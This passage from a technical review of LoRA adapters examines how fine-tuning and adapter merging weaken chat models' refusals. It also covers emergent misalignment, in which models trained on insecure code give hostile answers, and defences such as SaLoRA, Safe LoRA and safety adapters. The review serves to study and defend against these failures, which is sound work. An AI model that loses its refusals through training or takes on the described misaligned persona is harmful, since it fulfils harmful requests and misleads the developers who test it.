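Liu and colleagues picked the adapter for each input by comparing the input with the average of ten training examples from each task. On T5 this method scored 79.3% over four tasks and 76.5% over fifteen, within about 2 points of the score when the correct task is given. On Qwen3.5-4B it beat O-LoRA by 1.3 points over four tasks and by 4 points on a more varied set that includes writing.

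The usual objection to keeping a separate adapter for each task is storage. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) notes that memory and computation grow with every adapter, and *Merge before Forget* (2025) proposes merging each new update into a single shared LoRA. Storage matters with hundreds of tasks, but in Liu and colleagues' test, fifteen adapters together took up less than 5% as much space as the T5 model.

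If a developer can use only one model, the choice of method depends on what data they have kept. If they have the training data for all the tasks, joint training is the best option, and Laskar and colleagues also recommend it over sequential updates. READ suits a developer who has the old data and a set of finished adapters for tasks with fixed answers. Without old data, the least risky option is to keep the adapters frozen side by side with an overlap penalty, since a bad adapter can still be removed. Training a single adapter on one task after another makes sense only if the earlier tasks no longer matter.

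After each addition, the developer should rerun every earlier task and the general probes, and compare the scores with those of both the base model and the previous step. As soon as the score on an earlier task or a general probe drops by more than chance can explain, the developer should stop combining and give the new task its own adapter. Waiting is risky because losses build up from one task to the next, and a merged update is hard to remove.

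## Safety behaviour with one adapter and with several

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an adapter can weaken that behaviour as it can any other ability of the base model. Adapters trained on ordinary, harmless data have raised the share of harmful requests a model fulfils from under 1% to more than half. Removing the adapter restores the refusals. Combining adapters makes this much harder to test for, because each new adapter doubles the number of possible combinations. The single-adapter results below come from LoRA unless stated otherwise, and none come from bottleneck adapters.

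### Refusals after training on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. They first removed the examples that touched on safety. The model gave fully harmful answers to 0.3% of 330 harmful requests before training and to 25.2% after training with LoRA. The rate was 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning, two other types of adapter that add trained vectors for the attention layers to use.

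Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. Most were rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, each trained on only 1,600 examples. Three of the datasets contained general or coding instructions with direct answers, and the other two contained maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions. The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that some of the models fulfilled, with the range over datasets and three seeds:

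| Base model | Before training | LoRA, instruction data | Full fine-tuning, instruction data | LoRA, maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | not run | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | not run | 0.3–1.0% |

Instruction data caused most of the loss of safety, but the effect also depended on the base model. GSM8K raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, while only 4 of the 15 Gemma-3-12B adapters raised it by 10 points or more. Runs that used the same model and data but different seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so one safe run does not show that the training recipe is safe.

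*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which barely changed after the same kind of training in Cao and colleagues' study. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data instead raised the refusal rate of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 82% to 95%. A developer therefore can't predict how safety will change just from knowing that the training data are harmless.

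### What the adapted models still recognise

A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on each chat model's activations before adaptation and applying them unchanged afterwards, at two points in the input.

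At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the model's answer, the distance between the two groups had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the other models. Within each model, the harmful requests it went on to fulfil had moved furthest towards the harmless group.

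Adaptation therefore seems to leave the model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupt the step from recognition to refusal. The probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. They were also less accurate on requests from other collections, even before adaptation, so part of the near-perfect separation came from differences between the sources of harmful and harmless requests.

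### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws that no comment pointed out. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. These controls suggest that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the model's intentions as well as on the code itself.

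The strongest rates came from GPT-4o, at about 20% of answers. With a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the rate was 4.7%.

Turner and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after training just one rank-1 LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, uses the same set-up with α = 256. At rank 1, this makes the scaling constant 256, compared with 1 or 2 for many ordinary adapters, so the update can be strong even though the adapter is tiny.

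In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, using Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code. The model trained with rank-32 LoRA gave coherent, misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3% of the time.

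They attribute the gap to what each method can learn easily. A low-rank update can reduce the training loss by strengthening a general "bad character" direction that the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn just the coding habit. They tested the direction's role by adding it to another model that shared only pre-training with the first. This raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

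The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code does not extend to openly harmful data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about a fifth of Qwen2.5-32B's answers broadly misaligned. The insecure-code result also comes from one model family, and the two methods used different learning rates, so it doesn't establish that LoRA is generally worse.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

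The three direct comparisons do not favour either method consistently:

| Study and training data | Base model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.2% | 16.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, instruction data | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The first two rows give the share of harmful requests fulfilled, and the third gives the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

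Training settings explain most of the gap in the first row. Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. When they repeated full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16, the rate rose to 23.6%, close to LoRA's 25.2%. With a higher learning rate as well, it reached 46.4%. None of these studies matched the two methods on the target task, so their results can't separate the effect of the method from that of training harder. Adapters don't reliably preserve refusals, so a developer who chooses LoRA still has to test whether the model has lost them.

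### Whether capability benchmarks would reveal the change

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are a poor way to detect lost refusals. In a table of fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models in *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the general instruction model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and a maths model scored 79.0%. The instruction model fulfilled 21.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the maths model fulfilled 42.0%.

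Choosing an adapter by accuracy can select a less safe one. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of rank-64 adapter on commonsense questions. The adapter trained with PiSSA was the most accurate at 65.9%, but 10.1% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. The adapter trained with their own method was 65.7% accurate, and 0.7% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

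General quality sometimes falls along with refusals. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.00 to 6.68. A developer would have seen from this drop that something was wrong, but not that harmful answers had risen from 5.5% to 31.8%.

A damaged model can also be mistaken for a safe one because it no longer answers anything well. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs instead of one, the share of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 23.0%, and they suggested that overfitting had made the model worse at answering. A safety score is therefore only meaningful alongside a capability score.

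Refusal tests also miss emergent misalignment, because it appears in answers to harmless questions. Finding it requires asking open-ended questions and reading many answers. If 3.4% of answers are misaligned, a developer who reads 20 has about a 50% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

### Keeping refusals during training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 examples of harmful requests with safe answers to Alpaca, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to about 20 to 22%. The rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning, so the added examples reversed less than half of the increase.

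SaLoRA restricts the adapter itself. Its procedure for each adapted matrix W is:

1. Collect about 300 harmful requests with safe answers, and record the matrix's outputs on them.
2. Find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs, and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
3. Compute C = I − UUᵀ, which removes any part of a vector that lies along those directions.
4. Train the adapter with C fixed in front of it, so that the correction is CBA instead of BA.

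Suppose the outputs on harmful requests lie along (1, 0), and the frozen weight matrix W maps one such request to (5, 0). If the adapter's correction is (3, 4), plain LoRA returns (8, 4). SaLoRA removes the first component of the correction and returns (5, 4), so the component that carries the safety signal stays at 5.

SaLoRA also starts A and B from values related to the target task, and subtracts their initial product from the frozen weights so that the model starts out unchanged. Li, Si and colleagues trained four chat models on Alpaca and measured the share of unsafe answers to held-out harmful requests. These are the results at rank 16 for three of them:

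| Base model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

On commonsense questions, SaLoRA scored 62.9% at rank 16 and LoRA 59.2%, so the safety protection did not reduce accuracy there. Preparation took about seven minutes before a three-hour training run. The saved adapter is twice the usual size because it has to include the starting factors. Without its special starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on the target task.

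These results call for caution because the harmful requests used to build C and those used to test it both came from AdvBench, so the protected directions may suit that collection particularly well. C also does not leave the output unchanged in the small case, where (5, 4) differs from (5, 0) and later layers receive the difference. SaLoRA gives only weak protection against deliberately harmful training data. In a separate test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 5% of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, and attacks then succeeded 94 to 96% of the time with LoRA and 84 to 88% with SaLoRA.

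Li, Si and colleagues also explained the damage differently than Cao and colleagues did. Their probes lost more than 10 points of accuracy after LoRA training, and they concluded that the adapter had changed how the model represents harmful requests. But their probes averaged activations over a request and its safe answer, while Cao and colleagues read the end of the request separately. Both results fit a model that still recognises harm but has changed at the point where its answer begins.

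Safe LoRA, the competing method in the table, is applied after training. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it subtracts the weights of the unaligned model from those of the chat model to find a "safety subspace". It then projects the adapter's update onto that subspace wherever the update differs too much from it. The method needs the weights of both models and a similarity threshold, but no safety data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports a search over thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models.

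A weaker update is another option. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety without extra safety data. For LoRA, this amounts to scaling the update by a factor s, because

(1 − s)W + s(W + BA) = W + sBA

Here W must be the chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Merging towards its pre-trained ancestor, which has had no safety training, weakens safety instead. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that moving Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards their ancestors lowered their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text.

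### Adding a safety adapter

LoRA can also teach refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), LoRA training on harmful requests paired with refusals blocked nearly all the tested jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), with little loss of general ability. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone severely damaged performance, and the resulting models often refused harmless requests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also argues for LoRA in reasoning models, where safety training with full fine-tuning tends to reduce reasoning ability.

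*Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) proposes combining a safety adapter with a task adapter. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole models. Blending the weight changes from domain training and safety training made Llama-3 models for medicine and finance much safer, with little or no loss on tests of those subjects.

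Merging can dilute the safety adapter, as Tang and colleagues warn. A merge that halves every update also halves the one that produces refusals. Refusals trained into the base model before freezing avoid this particular problem, because scaling down the adapters moves the model back towards the base model's behaviour. Tang and colleagues recommend explicitly protecting safety adapters and never dropping one because a formula predicts that it will merge badly.

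### Merged models

Most studies of safety after merging test whole fine-tuned models, but merging LoRA adapters adds weight changes in the same way. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, found that common merging methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise, so one badly aligned model can make the merged model unsafe. They addressed this by generating safety examples and including them in the data used to tune the merge.

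Ma and colleagues merged the Llama-3-8B instruction model with a maths model and a coding model. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores give the share of harmful requests fulfilled, so lower is better:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model alone | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% |
| Maths model alone | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| Coding model alone | 61.3% | 90.4% | not reported |
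| All three, task arithmetic | 32.0% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| All three, TIES | 41.3% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| All three, Model Stock | 23.3% | 17.8% | 52.9% |
| All three, LED-Merging | 20.8% | 10.4% | 52.4% |

LED-Merging, the paper's own method, uses sample data to score how much each weight matters to each task. It keeps a model's change to a weight only if that weight matters in both the common base model and the fine-tuned one, and it discards changes at positions selected for more than one model. The merged model was at least as safe as the instruction model. So was the model merged with Model Stock, an older method, apart from a small difference on HarmBench. Every merge also lost at least 28 points on GSM8K.

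On Mistral-7B, the LED merge fulfilled 16.0% of HarmBench requests, against 54.8% for the instruction model, but it lost almost all of the maths model's gain on GSM8K. The maths model had raised the score from 50.2% to 75.4%, and the merge scored 50.3%.

The Mistral merge with TIES was less safe than either of its parts, fulfilling 79.8% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 53.1% for the instruction model and 69.6% for the maths model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also warns that components can each pass a safety test but fail it when combined. Checking an adapter's declared base model and update size does not help, since Aharon and colleagues note that a harmful adapter can pass both checks.

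### How many combinations there are to test

With n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, counting single adapters:

| Adapters | Pairs | All possible sets | Time to test all sets, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 7 days |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 | 20 years |

The number of combinations is larger if adapter strengths vary. If each of ten adapters can be off, at half strength or at full strength, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 settings with at least one adapter on.

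Testing only the pairs takes less work, but it can miss failures that appear only when more adapters are combined. Suppose the model still refuses harmful requests when the change along some direction is 3 or less, and three adapters each add 1.2 along it. Every pair adds 2.4 and passes, but all three together add 3.6 and fail.

A developer can make the problem manageable by limiting what the system may load. Suppose the ten adapters consist of six for domains and four for languages, and the rules allow at most one of each. That leaves 6 + 4 + 6 × 4 = 34 sets instead of 1,023. A seventh domain adapter adds five sets to test, whereas without the rule an eleventh adapter would add 1,024. A workable policy follows from this:

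1. **List the permitted sets, with the strength of each adapter,** and have the serving software reject everything else. A developer who ships one merged model has a single set, which needs a full test after each addition.
2. **Test the exact files that will run.** Seeds alone moved the harmful rate by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' study, so a test of another adapter from the same recipe doesn't count.
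3. **Use three kinds of question:** harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and open-ended questions for broader misbehaviour. Where a set includes a language adapter, ask them in that language too. If a model fulfils none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate on such requests is probably below about 1%.
4. **Report the worst set and the worst category of harm.** Tang and colleagues recommend worst-case figures over averages, and Qi and colleagues found that refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakened more than others.
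5. **Repeat the test on any failing set with fresh requests.** With a 5% false alarm rate, 34 sets produce one or two false alarms on average. If the failure persists, remove the set from the list.
6. **Retest every permitted set when the base model changes,** and test every set that contains a new or retrained adapter. A person should make the final decision about borderline sets.

When there are too many permitted adapter combinations to test them all, a probe could help decide which to test first. Cao and colleagues' probe takes its reading at the last token before the answer, so it needs only one pass per request and no generated text. Within a single base model, it ranked adapted versions by lost refusals with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93, so a developer could run the full test on the worst-ranked combinations first. They tested the probe only on single adapters and full fine-tuning,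 so a good reading on a combination should not replace the full test.
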